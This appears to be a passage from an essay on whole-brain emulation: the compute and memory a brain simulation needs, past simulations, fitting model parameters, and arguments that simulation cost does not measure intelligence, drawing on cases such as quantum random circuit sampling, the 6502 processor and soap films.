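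| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | FLOP/s | Memory | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 6,200 | small | small | one graphics processor (GPU) |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | small | small | one GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 200 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 1 to 2 terabytes | a small cluster of GPUs |
| Human | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | about 10¹⁹ | 1 to 3 petabytes | one of the largest AI clusters |

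The range for the mouse is wide because the two documents disagree. The full report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the website gives 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶. The website's figure fits the human estimate better, since both are roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron. The difference matters little for hardware, because memory determines the size of the cluster. The largest GPU that Zanichelli and colleagues consider has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a mouse model of 2 terabytes needs at least seven of them.

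A realistic simulation could need more computing power than either model. Some researchers think a realistic neuron needs hundreds of compartments, which would raise the figures in proportion. Both models also leave out neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. Their synapses can't change permanently, so neither model could form a lasting memory. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation with fixed synapses would resemble "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", which is the inability to store new memories. The 2025 human model would therefore not do everything a brain does, even if the rest of it were right.

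### Memory and communication

Computers that could in theory run the human model already exist. The 10¹⁹ FLOP/s are operations on 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than those scientists normally use but faster to process. Colossus, a cluster that xAI assembled from 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, can in theory perform more than 10²⁰ of these operations per second. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model's 1 to 3 petabytes.

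The difficulty is moving the data. If the model occupies 2 petabytes and the program reads all of it at every 0.1-millisecond step, it must read 2 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so 100,000 of them can read around 3 × 10¹⁷. The simulation would run some sixty times slower than real time, with most of the arithmetic units idle while they waited for data. The chips must also exchange data about which neurons have fired, over links that are slower than their memory.

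Hardware trends are making this imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory and performs about 42,000 times as many operations per second. Forecasts that compare a brain model's FLOP/s with a computer's will therefore tend to predict real-time simulation too early.

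An event-driven simulation avoids much of the traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives there. If a neuron fires once per second, each of its output synapses needs no update in 9,999 of every 10,000 time steps. With 86 billion neurons, 10,000 synapses each and one spike per second, about 9 × 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ updates per second, ten thousand times as many.

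The real saving is smaller because the program has to keep the coming events in order, and the saving shrinks as neurons fire more often. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons gain less than simple ones because their state changes continuously between spikes. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses would reduce the total by several orders of magnitude. Some chips have this method built in, including those in Hala Point, a machine Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. It has room for 128 billion synapses and 1.15 billion neurons, a little over 1% of the number in a human brain.

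### Simulations that researchers have run

According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, present supercomputers can simulate whole small nervous systems and simplified versions of mammal-sized brains. The table shows the size of some of these simulations and how long the computer took for each simulated second.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Machine | Seconds per simulated second |
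|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | simple spiking neurons | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| Columns of cortex, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | six compartments per neuron | IBM Blue Gene | 5,942 |
| Network with learning synapses, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | simple spiking neurons | IBM Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | integrate-and-fire neurons | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
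| Digital Twin Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | integrate-and-fire neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | many compartments per neuron | Fugaku | about 32 |

Izhikevich's simulation had more neurons than a human brain, and one second of activity took 50 days to simulate. His 27 processors could not store a quadrillion synapses, so the program recomputed each neuron's connections each time it needed them. It therefore had no place to record that a particular synapse had grown stronger. A network simulated this way cannot learn or reproduce the wiring of an actual brain.

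The cerebellum run provides a check on the roadmap's level 4 estimate, which is based on 10,000 operations per synapse per second. The K computer could perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and took 578 seconds to simulate one second, enough time for about 1.2 million operations per synapse. Much of the difference probably comes from processors waiting for data and from updating the neurons themselves. Real programs may therefore need a hundred times the computing power that a count of the equations suggests.

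The models' abilities had little to do with their size. Tadashi Yamazaki's team tested its cerebellum model on a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, its outer layer. In the simulation, their firing rate varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second during the reflex, compared with 20 to 100 in animals.

The Digital Twin Brain, the Fudan University model of all 86 billion neurons, takes its neuron density and long-range connections from brain scans. Its builders adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person looking at pictures in a scanner. Across the cortex, the correlation with the real scan was 0.75. Its predictions of how strongly people would react to emotional images had a correlation of 0.655 with their ratings. But this type of scan measures blood flow, and each measurement averages over hundreds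 of thousands of neurons. Many different networks could produce the same averages, so the match does not show that the model's individual neurons behave as they do in a brain.

Smaller models have come closer to the biology. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss programme that began in 2005, built a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Each neuron had many compartments and a realistic shape. When the team stimulated the model as if something had touched the rat's whiskers, the timing of its neurons' responses matched recordings from animals to within milliseconds. Silencing chosen neurons in the model also reproduced the effects of silencing them in a living animal.

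Blue Brain had no wiring diagram, so its software placed synapses where branches of different neurons came close together, then removed most of them until the density matched measurements. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain is realistically connected only in a statistical sense. A model of mouse visual cortex that the Allen Institute published in 2020 had the same problem but was a more useful test. It had about 230,000 neurons, only 52,000 of them detailed. Independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about how the cortex is wired. In another comparison, the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, and researchers had to adjust its connections.

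The 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex combined this level of detail with much greater size. Yamazaki's group and the Allen Institute ran it on Fugaku, the supercomputer that succeeded the K computer, and divided the cortex into 86 connected regions. Fugaku simulated millions of detailed neurons about 32 times slower than real time. The simulated neurons could not learn, and they received little of the sensory input that a living mouse's cortex gets.

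Zanichelli and colleagues describe most human-scale simulations as feasibility studies, meant to show that a computer can run a network of that size. Nobody has shown that one of these networks can reason, plan or use language. But their connections are mostly guesses, and even perfect models of neurons would fail if they were wired together wrongly, so the lack of these abilities is not evidence that the models leave out necessary chemistry.

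### Finding the parameters

All the figures so far are for running a finished model. Someone must first find the model's parameters, the fixed numbers that make it a model of a particular brain. They include which neurons connect, how strong each connection is and how many ion channels of each type a piece of membrane contains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides this work into scanning the brain's structure and discovering how its parts behave, which it treats as largely independent problems.

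Scanning is expensive but getting cheaper. Schons reports a Wellcome Trust estimate that taking the images needed to map a mouse brain's connections would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Checking by hand that software had traced each neuron correctly would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Better software has since reduced the need for checking. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall from about $16,000 for the first worm map in 1986 to close to $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $70 million and a human brain $86 billion. Imaging a human brain within ten years at present speeds would still take around 30,000 electron microscopes.

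A wiring diagram leaves most of the model's parameters unknown. Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and how big it is, and in mouse cortex, at least, size is a good guide to strength. But the images reveal little about the cells' receptors and ion channels, which determine how a neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers therefore adjust the unknown parameters until the model's activity matches recordings from living tissue, a process called fitting.

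Fitting a model's parameters can take far more computation than running the fitted model, since each trial set of parameters requires a new simulation. If a model runs a hundred times slower than real time, a million trials of one simulated second each would take the computer about three years. Newer programs reduce the number of trials by calculating in which direction to adjust each parameter, as programs for training neural networks do. The builders of the Digital Twin Brain first tuned a network of 0.2 billion neurons, then carried the settings over to the one with 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much computation fitting takes in general, because it varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

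More computing power cannot supply information that the recordings lack. Very different combinations of channels and synapses can produce the same activity, so a model may match every recording and still be wrong when its inputs change. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by stimulating single neurons and watching how others respond. This is practical in small transparent animals, but no method can do it for most of a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording from every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. They conclude that researchers will have to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to scans of larger brains. They identify a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

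### Turing's Wager

Alan Turing gave an early version of this worry in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One argument held that people cannot be machines because nobody can write down a complete set of rules for their behaviour. Turing replied that a machine can follow rules that observers would never discover by watching it.

Turing's example was a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried, and suggested that a thousand years would not be enough.

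Later writers turned the challenge into an argument about neuroscience, now known as Turing's Wager. The argument is that if nobody can work out a tiny program from its behaviour, nobody will work out a full mathematical description of the brain, which is far more complicated. Andrew Thwaites and colleagues defended this conclusion in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (2017).

The wager is about finding a model, so it would hold even if running the model took no computing power. It applies most strongly to reconstructing a person from what she says and does. Neuroscientists have more evidence than that, since they can also examine the brain's wiring and stimulate individual cells. Anyone allowed to read the Manchester computer's memory could have copied Turing's program in an afternoon. His program was also unusually hard to predict from examples, because knowing its reply to one number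 apparently didn't help in predicting its reply to the next. Animals are easier to predict this way because they tend to react similarly to similar situations.

Even a sound version of the wager would count only against copying an existing brain, and would leave premise 3 untouched.

### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best test of the extent to which the parameters can be found. By the usual count it has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Modelling each neuron with five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments would take about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s in total, which a laptop can easily supply. Yet scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for over 25 years, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, and no model yet reproduces its full range of behaviour.

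The electrical properties of most of the worm's neurons are unknown. The most precise way to measure them is to press a fine glass pipette against the cell, which means cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one or a few cells at a time. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had such measurements for only a few types of ion channel and had to borrow values for the rest from other species. Most of the worm's neurons also seem not to spike. They pass on voltages that rise and fall smoothly, so an integrate-and-fire model, the simplest shortcut, would be wrong for them.

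Many signals do not follow the wiring diagram. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift between cells and can act on neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict. Two worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

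Recordings of the worm's neural activity are still incomplete. In one of the largest sets, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each and tracked about 150 neurons per worm, half the total, at fewer than two images per second. The worm bends as it crawls, which makes it hard to track individual neurons.

The best models have had to work around these gaps. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical measurements and assigned values to the rest by grouping similar cells. A program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recorded neural activity. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does, but it has no other behaviour.

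Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If errors kept falling with more data at the rate they observed, extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring the missing parameters directly, by systematically stimulating the worm's neurons and recording the effects until they know how every cell responds to its inputs. They expect the experiments to take thousands of hours. The finished simulation should run on ordinary consumer hardware, so computing power is not an obstacle.

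## Why a costly simulation does not show that a system is intelligent

Many things that do no thinking take as much computing power to simulate as a brain, and some take far more. The computing power needed to simulate a brain is therefore not a measure of how much thinking goes on in it. Even if simulating every atom of the neurons takes about 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s, it does not follow that a machine needs anything like that much to think as well as a person.

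### Water and weather

On the website Physics Forums, a user called ktoz gave the example of a bottle of water that someone shakes hard for a couple of seconds, and guessed that modelling it exactly would take every computer on Earth hundreds of years. At the level of atoms, that guess is far too low. Half a litre of water contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. With the same time step and the same 1,000 operations per atom as in the neuron example, a real-time simulation needs:

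5 × 10²⁵ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps per second × 1,000 operations = 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s

Simulating every atom in a shaken half-litre bottle takes the same amount of computation as simulating every atom in 86 billion neurons, because the neurons also fill about half a litre and an atom takes about the same work to simulate wherever it is. El Capitan would need around 2 × 10¹⁸ years to simulate two seconds. Shaking the bottle doesn't change the amount of computation at this level of detail, since a still bottle contains just as many atoms.

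Simulating water takes a lot of computation even when it is modelled as a continuous fluid rather than as molecules. If the water moves at a metre per second in a bottle five centimetres wide, the smallest eddies are about 15 micrometres across. Half a litre divides into about 1.5 × 10¹¹ cells of that size. With 1,000 operations per cell and a time step of 15 microseconds, the simulation needs about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, even without bubbles and splashes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated roughly the same figure for a human brain model with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons.

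Simulating every eddy in a hurricane would take more computing power than simulating a brain down to the position of each protein complex in its cells. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that such a brain model would need 10³⁰ FLOP/s. In a storm 1,000 kilometres across and 15 kilometres high, the smallest eddies are about a millimetre wide, so following all of them takes around 10²⁵ grid cells and more than 10³² FLOP/s. Forecasters can still predict a hurricane's path using grid cells a kilometre or more across, because the path depends very little on individual gusts.

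Simulating the water or the hurricane takes a lot of computation because each has a great many parts that affect one another, as does almost any large piece of matter. Neither solves a problem, and nobody can read the answer to a question from the water once it settles.

### Random circuit sampling

Unlike water, quantum chips are built to compute, and one of the tasks they perform can take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe.

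The task is random circuit sampling. A quantum chip contains qubits, which are parts with two states, like the electron spins described earlier. Experimenters pick a random sequence of operations, called a circuit. In each cycle, the chip applies a randomly chosen operation to every qubit and then an operation that links neighbouring pairs. The experimenters then measure the qubits and get a string of 0s and 1s. They run the same circuit many times, collecting a string each time. The circuit makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with those probabilities.

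To score a chip with n qubits, experimenters calculate how likely a perfect chip would be to produce each of the strings they got. They then compute:

score = 2ⁿ × (average calculated probability) − 1

Strings from coin flips score about 0, and strings from a perfect chip score about 1.

Google Quantum AI's *Willow Spec Sheet* (2024) reports a five-minute run on 103 qubits with 40 cycles that would take a supercomputer an estimated 10²⁵ years. The run scored 0.1%, which is roughly what would result if one string in a thousand came from a perfect chip and the rest from coin flips.

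The estimate is for Frontier, an American supercomputer with a peak speed of about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If Frontier ran at a fifth of that speed, it would perform about 10⁵⁰ operations in 10²⁵ years. Performing that many operations in the five minutes Willow took would require about 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times more than simulating 86 billion neurons atom by atom would require. If the computation needed to simulate a system measured its intelligence, Willow would be far more intelligent than any person.

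The figure of 10²⁵ years depends heavily on how much memory the computer is assumed to have. In *The Google Willow thing* (2024), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has worked on the theory behind these experiments, gives about 300 million years for a computer with as much memory as it needs. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025), a paper from Google's team, gives about a billion years for calculating a single amplitude with unlimited memory. Even if we use the 300-million-year figure, running the simulation in real time would take about 10³¹ FLOP/s, more than the roadmap's estimate for protein complexes.

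Estimates of this kind have fallen sharply before. In 2019 Google reported a run on its 53-qubit Sycamore chip and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years to match it. IBM replied that the Summit supercomputer could do it in about two and a half days by storing the whole quantum state on its hard disks (Aaronson, *Quantum supremacy*). In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several experiments under the same assumptions, including unlimited memory, and estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 11 days to match Sycamore.

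Sedrakyan and colleagues also ran their own circuit on 78 qubits of an IBM chip, which produced a million strings in 22 seconds. They estimate that Frontier would need 1,200 years to do the same, even with about a hundred million times its actual memory. With its actual memory, the fastest method they found would take 290 million years.

An estimate of the computing resources a simulation needs applies only to the methods that somebody has tried. IBM's team ran another random-circuit experiment with 70 qubits and estimated how much memory a classical simulation would need. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) describes a method that ran on eight GPUs and whose largest block of data was 256 times smaller than IBM had estimated. IBM then redesigned the experiment to make it harder to simulate. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026)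 note in *Quantum Advantage* that finding the best classical method for a quantum problem is often an open research question.

The computation required also depends on how much of a system's behavior an imitation has to reproduce. Someone who only wants a high score can sometimes divide the circuit into parts and simulate them separately, which takes far less computation than sampling from the whole circuit. Sedrakyan and colleagues tried such attacks on their own circuit, and none reached the chip's score with less computation than a full simulation.

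The strings from Willow are useless for reasoning. The circuit is random, so it doesn't represent a question, and no string is the right answer. Google's team collected 100 million strings from one circuit, out of about 10³¹ possible strings, so they would almost never see the same one twice and could not tell which was most likely. No one can check the output directly either, because calculating the probabilities takes about as long as simulating the chip. The team instead estimated the score by removing some links between qubits and testing the separate patches that remained. Google acknowledges in *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip* that the benchmark "has no known real-world applications".

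One use for this kind of sampling is producing random numbers that a customer can trust. The customer sends fresh circuits to the owner of a quantum computer, who has to return strings faster than an ordinary computer could fake them. The customer later checks some of the strings on supercomputers. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2025), a test produced 30,010 valid samples, and checking one circuit took about 100 seconds on the whole Frontier supercomputer. The scheme works because the strings are unpredictable and take a lot of computation to fake, but neither property makes them useful for planning or proving something.

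### The 6502 processor

Simulating a system can also take a lot of computation even when reproducing its useful work takes very little. The Apple I used the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, and the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console used close relatives of it. Most machines ran the 6502 at about 1 MHz, or a million clock cycles per second.

Enthusiasts dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced its wiring. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* reports 3,510 transistors and describes a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire. Whenever the clock signal changes, such a simulator works out which transistors are on, which wires they connect and what voltage those wires take. The new voltages switch other transistors, so it repeats the calculation until the voltages stop changing. The simulated chip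 can run the original video games.

The simulation is also slow. On a high-end processor from 2020, *perfect6502*, an optimised version, runs at only 1/30 the speed of a 1 MHz chip.

An emulator leaves out the 6502's transistors. It stores the contents of the chip's registers, which total seven bytes, and of the memory attached to the chip. To carry out an instruction, the emulator reads its code and makes the change it specifies. To add two numbers, the original chip passes signals through a network of transistors that works out each binary digit and carry, while the emulator uses the addition circuit of the computer it runs on.

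Hackaday's *a 150mhz 6502 co processor* (2016) reported a 6502 emulated at 150 MHz on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In *PiTubeDirect*, the programmer hoglet67 gives 274 MHz for the Pi Zero, one of the cheapest models. According to a post in the forum thread *How far can a 6502 be pushed?*, a Raspberry Pi can now emulate the chip at up to 500 MHz. *The MOnSter 6502*, a version other hobbyists built from separate transistors, is slower than the original chip because its much larger parts take longer to charge.

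| Version of the 6502 | Speed | Compared with a 1 MHz chip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of every transistor, on a high-end 2020 processor | about 0.03 MHz | 1/30 |
| Rebuilt from separate transistors | about 0.05 MHz | 1/20 |
| Original chip | 1 MHz | 1 |
| Emulation of its instructions, on a Pi Zero | 274 MHz | 274 |
| Emulation of its instructions, fastest reported | up to 500 MHz | up to 500 |

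The Pi Zero emulates the 6502 more than 8,000 times as fast as *perfect6502* simulates it, even though the Pi Zero is a much weaker computer than the one running *perfect6502*. Its clock runs at about 1,000 MHz, so it uses fewer than four of its own cycles to emulate each 6502 cycle.

Simulating the chip atom by atom would take far more computation. The chip is about four millimetres square, and its top hundredth of a millimetre contains around 8 × 10¹⁸ atoms. At 1,000 operations per atom per femtosecond, simulating that layer takes 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP/s, as much as simulating 13,000 of the example neurons. Emulating the same chip at its original speed takes about four million clock cycles per second on a Pi Zero. The two figures differ by a factor of around 10³⁰.

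The computation that a simulation uses is therefore an upper bound on the computation that a function needs. If a simulation that performs 10²² FLOP/s does everything a system does, then the system's function needs at most 10²² FLOP/s and might need far less. Showing that it can't be done with less requires a lower bound, which must hold for every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of. Inferring that a system is intelligent because simulating it takes a lot of computation is a mistake, because it uses an upper bound as though it were a lower bound.

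The 6502 is an easy case because its designers published a manual that explains what each instruction does. Even so, the manual wasn't enough to write an emulator that ran every game, because some games used undocumented instructions or depended on exactly how many cycles an operation took. Nobody has a manual for the brain, but as with Turing's Wager, the difficulty of finding a model doesn't increase the computation needed to run it.

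### Soap films and hard problems

Simulation cost would be better evidence of useful computation if ordinary physical processes could quickly solve problems that computers cannot. The usual example is a soap film, which seems to form the shortest network connecting a set of points.

The shortest road network connecting a set of towns often includes extra junctions. If four towns lie at the corners of a square with sides of one kilometre, roads along three sides total 3 kilometres, and two diagonal roads total about 2.83. Adding two junctions inside the square, each joining three roads at 120 degrees, reduces the total to about 2.73. Finding the shortest such network, called a Steiner tree, is NP-hard.

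To solve the problem with soap film, people put pegs between two glass plates to represent the towns, dip the plates in soapy water and lift them out. A film forms between the pegs and shortens, because a shorter film has less energy. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor argued that the number of steps the film takes to solve the problem grows only in proportion to the number of pegs. Since a computer can simulate classical physics with at most a polynomial slowdown, they concluded that computers must be able to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

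The argument depends on the soap film finding the shortest network. Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), compares the film to a rock in a mountain crevice. The rock would have less energy at the bottom of the mountain, but it would first have to roll uphill to get there, so it stays where it is. A soap film can similarly get stuck in a local minimum, a network that no small change would shorten even though a very different network would be shorter.

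Someone in an online discussion had bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap films failed to find the shortest network. Aaronson couldn't find one, so he bought glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap and ran the experiment himself, mostly with three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually but not always formed the shortest network, and it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could produce completely different networks. Some films left pegs unconnected, and some contained triangular bubbles, which can't occur in a shortest network. Sometimes a film started in a poor arrangement and slowly improved, which could take about ten seconds even with four or five pegs. Aaronson expected it to take longer with more.

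A more systematic experiment gave similar results. Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008), in *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, placed six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. The shortest network runs along five of the sides, so its length is 5 if each side has length 1. With pins 0.8 millimetres thick, the most common film had a length of 1 + √19, or about 5.36, which is 7% too long. Using thicker pins or lifting the plates out differently produced other arrangements. *On Measurement and Computation* (2011) reports that the method works with fewer than about five points and fails with ten or more.

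A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, often within a fraction of a second. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard in some simplified models, but Aaronson suggests that evolution probably favoured proteins without local minima to get stuck in, since an unreliable protein would put an organism at a disadvantage. If someone designed an artificial protein to represent a hard mathematical problem, there would be no reason to expect it to fold as quickly or reliably.

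People show no sign of solving such problems efficiently either. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson points out that anyone who could solve every NP problem quickly could also factor enormous numbers, a task people do much worse than computers. If human thinking is hard to simulate, he argues, the reason is almost certainly not that people are good at problems complexity theorists call intractable.

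### Aaronson's waterfall test

A defender of the inference might reply that water does compute its own future state. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that almost any physical system can count as running any program. Aaronson discusses a waterfall version of this argument, which he associates with Hilary Putnam and John Searle.

Under the laws of physics, a million different starting states of a waterfall lead to a million different final states. We can label each starting state with a chess position, and the final state it leads to with a good move in that position. Under this labelling, the waterfall turns positions into good moves, so by this argument it plays chess. With different labels, the same waterfall would factor numbers or simulate another waterfall. Searle used this to argue that what a computation means always depends on an observer.

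Aaronson replies by asking how someone would actually use a waterfall to choose a move. The person would have to:

1. turn the chess position into a starting state of the waterfall;
2. let the water fall;
3. turn the final state back into a chess move.

Suppose that the best move in one position is to take a bishop, and that the waterfall's matching starting state leads to final state 7. Somebody has to work out that this is the best move before writing "take the bishop" beside state 7. The list of labels therefore contains all the knowledge of chess, and the player could look up the position directly without the waterfall. A list covering every position would be impossibly long, so in practice the player would need a program to produce the labels, and that program would have to be good at chess.

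The test is whether consulting the system makes the problem easier. A waterfall makes chess easier only if encoding the position and decoding the move together take clearly less work than finding an equally good move without the waterfall. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, another program plays equally well without one and needs similar amounts of time and memory. He has no proof, but he considers the conjecture overwhelmingly likely.

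He adds that the encoding and decoding must be too simple to solve the problem by themselves, or the test would prove nothing. A chess computer meets this condition because typing in a position and reading a move off the screen take no skill at chess. Without the computer, the typist would have to find the move some other way.

A brain passes the test too. To get a grandmaster's advice, someone only has to show her the board and listen to what she says, and neither step requires knowing good moves from bad ones. Encoding and decoding are just as simple when she translates a letter or plans a journey. So brains do perform useful computation, and the waterfall argument gives no reason to doubt it.

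But passing the test does not show how much computation the task needs. A chess program on a phone also passes, and it plays better than the grandmaster. Simulating her neurons atom by atom would take about 5 × 10⁴³ FLOP/s, while the phone performs perhaps 10¹² at most. The simulation figure therefore overestimates the computation required for expert chess by a factor of more than 10³¹.

The result also depends on the task. Using Willow makes it much easier to sample from Willow's circuit, but there is no reason to think it would help anyone play chess. Engineers still tow model ships through water tanks to measure drag that would take a lot of computation to calculate accurately. The easiest way to find out exactly what nearly any object will do is to observe the object itself. A brain is very hard to beat at behaving exactly like itself, but brain-equivalent AI does not have to reproduce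 a brain's exact behavior.

Aaronson applies the test to whole systems, but we can also apply it to parts of a brain. Suppose one model of the grandmaster's brain tracks only spikes and synapse strengths, and a second also tracks the position of every molecule. If the first model finds moves just as good as the second, the molecular detail contributes no more to her chess than the waterfall does. If the first plays badly and adding the molecules fixes it, her chess depends on some of that detail. Nobody can run this experiment on a human brain yet, but it shows what kind of evidence would support premise 2.

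### The argument from natural selection

The best defence of the inference is that natural selection shaped brains, but not waterfalls, over hundreds of millions of years. Animals that perceived, remembered and decided better left more offspring. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses around a fifth of its energy at rest, so selection should have removed parts that used a lot of energy and did nothing useful. On this view, the brain's complexity, unlike a hurricane's, is evidence of useful computation.

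The defence is right that selection matters. Before examining a brain, we should expect more of its structure to serve a purpose than we would in a waterfall. Proteins are evidence for this, since those in living cells fold far more reliably than random chains.

But natural selection acts on the burden a feature places on the animal, not on the computation needed to simulate that feature. The molecules in a neuron collide trillions of times a second whether or not the collisions help the animal think. These collisions place no extra burden on the animal, but tracking them takes nearly all the computation in an atom-by-atom simulation. Selection would therefore not have favored brains that are easier to simulate, even if most of the brain's physics were irrelevant to thought.

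Selection shaped other organs too. The heart evolved to pump blood, and simulating one atom by atom would take about as much computation as simulating a brain that way. Yet a fairly simple machine can pump a patient's blood for hours during heart surgery. Much of the heart's complexity lets it grow and repair itself, which the machine doesn't do. Neurons also have to grow, feed themselves and repair damage, so some of their chemistry must serve purposes that have little to do with thinking.

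A defender can reasonably answer that pumping blood is a simple job, while the brain processes information, which may need a great deal of computation. But this is a claim about the brain's job, and the brain's complexity can't establish it. The defender would have to show that the details that make a brain simulation need so much computation improve the brain's performance, rather than only keeping its cells alive. Whether natural selection made use of those details, or kept them from affecting the brain's signals, is partly a question for biology.

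Even a detail that improves performance might have a substitute that takes less computation. Brains are made of living cells and evolved through small changes to brains that already worked, so evolution could easily have missed simpler designs. For example, a molecule might help a neuron add up its inputs, but a computer could do the same addition in one step. To rule out such substitutes, the defender needs a lower bound on the computation that human cognitive tasks require by any method.

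*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* explains why anyone who claims that a program could never pass as human has to say something about the resources it would need. In principle, a program could hold a conversation of limited length by looking up each reply in a giant table of every possible exchange, though the table would not fit in the observable universe. Aaronson allows that critics may conjecture that writing or running a program that passes as human takes an astronomical amount of resources, but he sees little prospect of anyone proving it in the foreseeable future.

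Without a proof that intelligence requires as much computation as a detailed brain simulation, a defender of that claim could collect evidence task by task, by showing that performance drops whenever a model leaves out some biological detail and that no mechanism that needs less computation restores it. A machine that did the task as well with much less computation would refute the claim for that task, as chess programs already have for chess.

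## Whether evolution separated the brain's signals from the rest of its chemistry

Premise 2, that thinking depends in detail on the brain's physical processes, is partly a claim about natural selection. One view is that selection must have shielded the brain's signals from most of its chemistry, since a brain whose signals changed with every random molecular event would be useless to an animal. Others hold the opposite view, that most of the chemistry must have a function, because animals that used energy to maintain a brain full of unused material would have lost out to animals that needed less.

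### Lee and Hanson

On the podcast EconTalk, the economist Robin Hanson predicted that within a few decades people would scan human brains and "port" them to computers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee replied in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (January 2011) that there was no reason to think this would ever work.

Lee's case rests on a distinction between emulation and simulation. The designers of a digital computer write a specification of the behaviour that matters. An emulator can follow this and ignore everything else, such as the exact voltage in each wire. Because the specification is mathematically exact, a good emulator behaves like the original for as long as it runs. A brain has no designer and no specification, so anyone who models it must guess which details matter. Lee calls the result a simulation, which is at best approximately right. He expected small errors in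 the model of each neuron to grow into large ones, as they do in weather models.

Lee defines "emulation" so that nobody can emulate a natural system. If the word instead means any copy that does the same job, the dispute becomes a factual one about whether some short list of features is enough for the brain's function, and whether researchers can find that list without a designer's help.

The 6502 processor is some evidence that a specification matters less than Lee thought, since its manual was not enough to write an emulator that ran every game. His comparison with the weather is also weak, and he soon conceded that readers' objections to it were mostly good. One of those readers, Vilhelm S, didn't care whether a copy of him would choose cornflakes or porridge three months later. It is harmless for a copy to diverge from the original in this way as long as the model's rules are right.

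Hanson, in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, answered with an argument about what brains are for. He defined a signal processor as a system designed to maintain an intended relation between particular inputs and outputs, and he counted natural selection as a designer. In outline:

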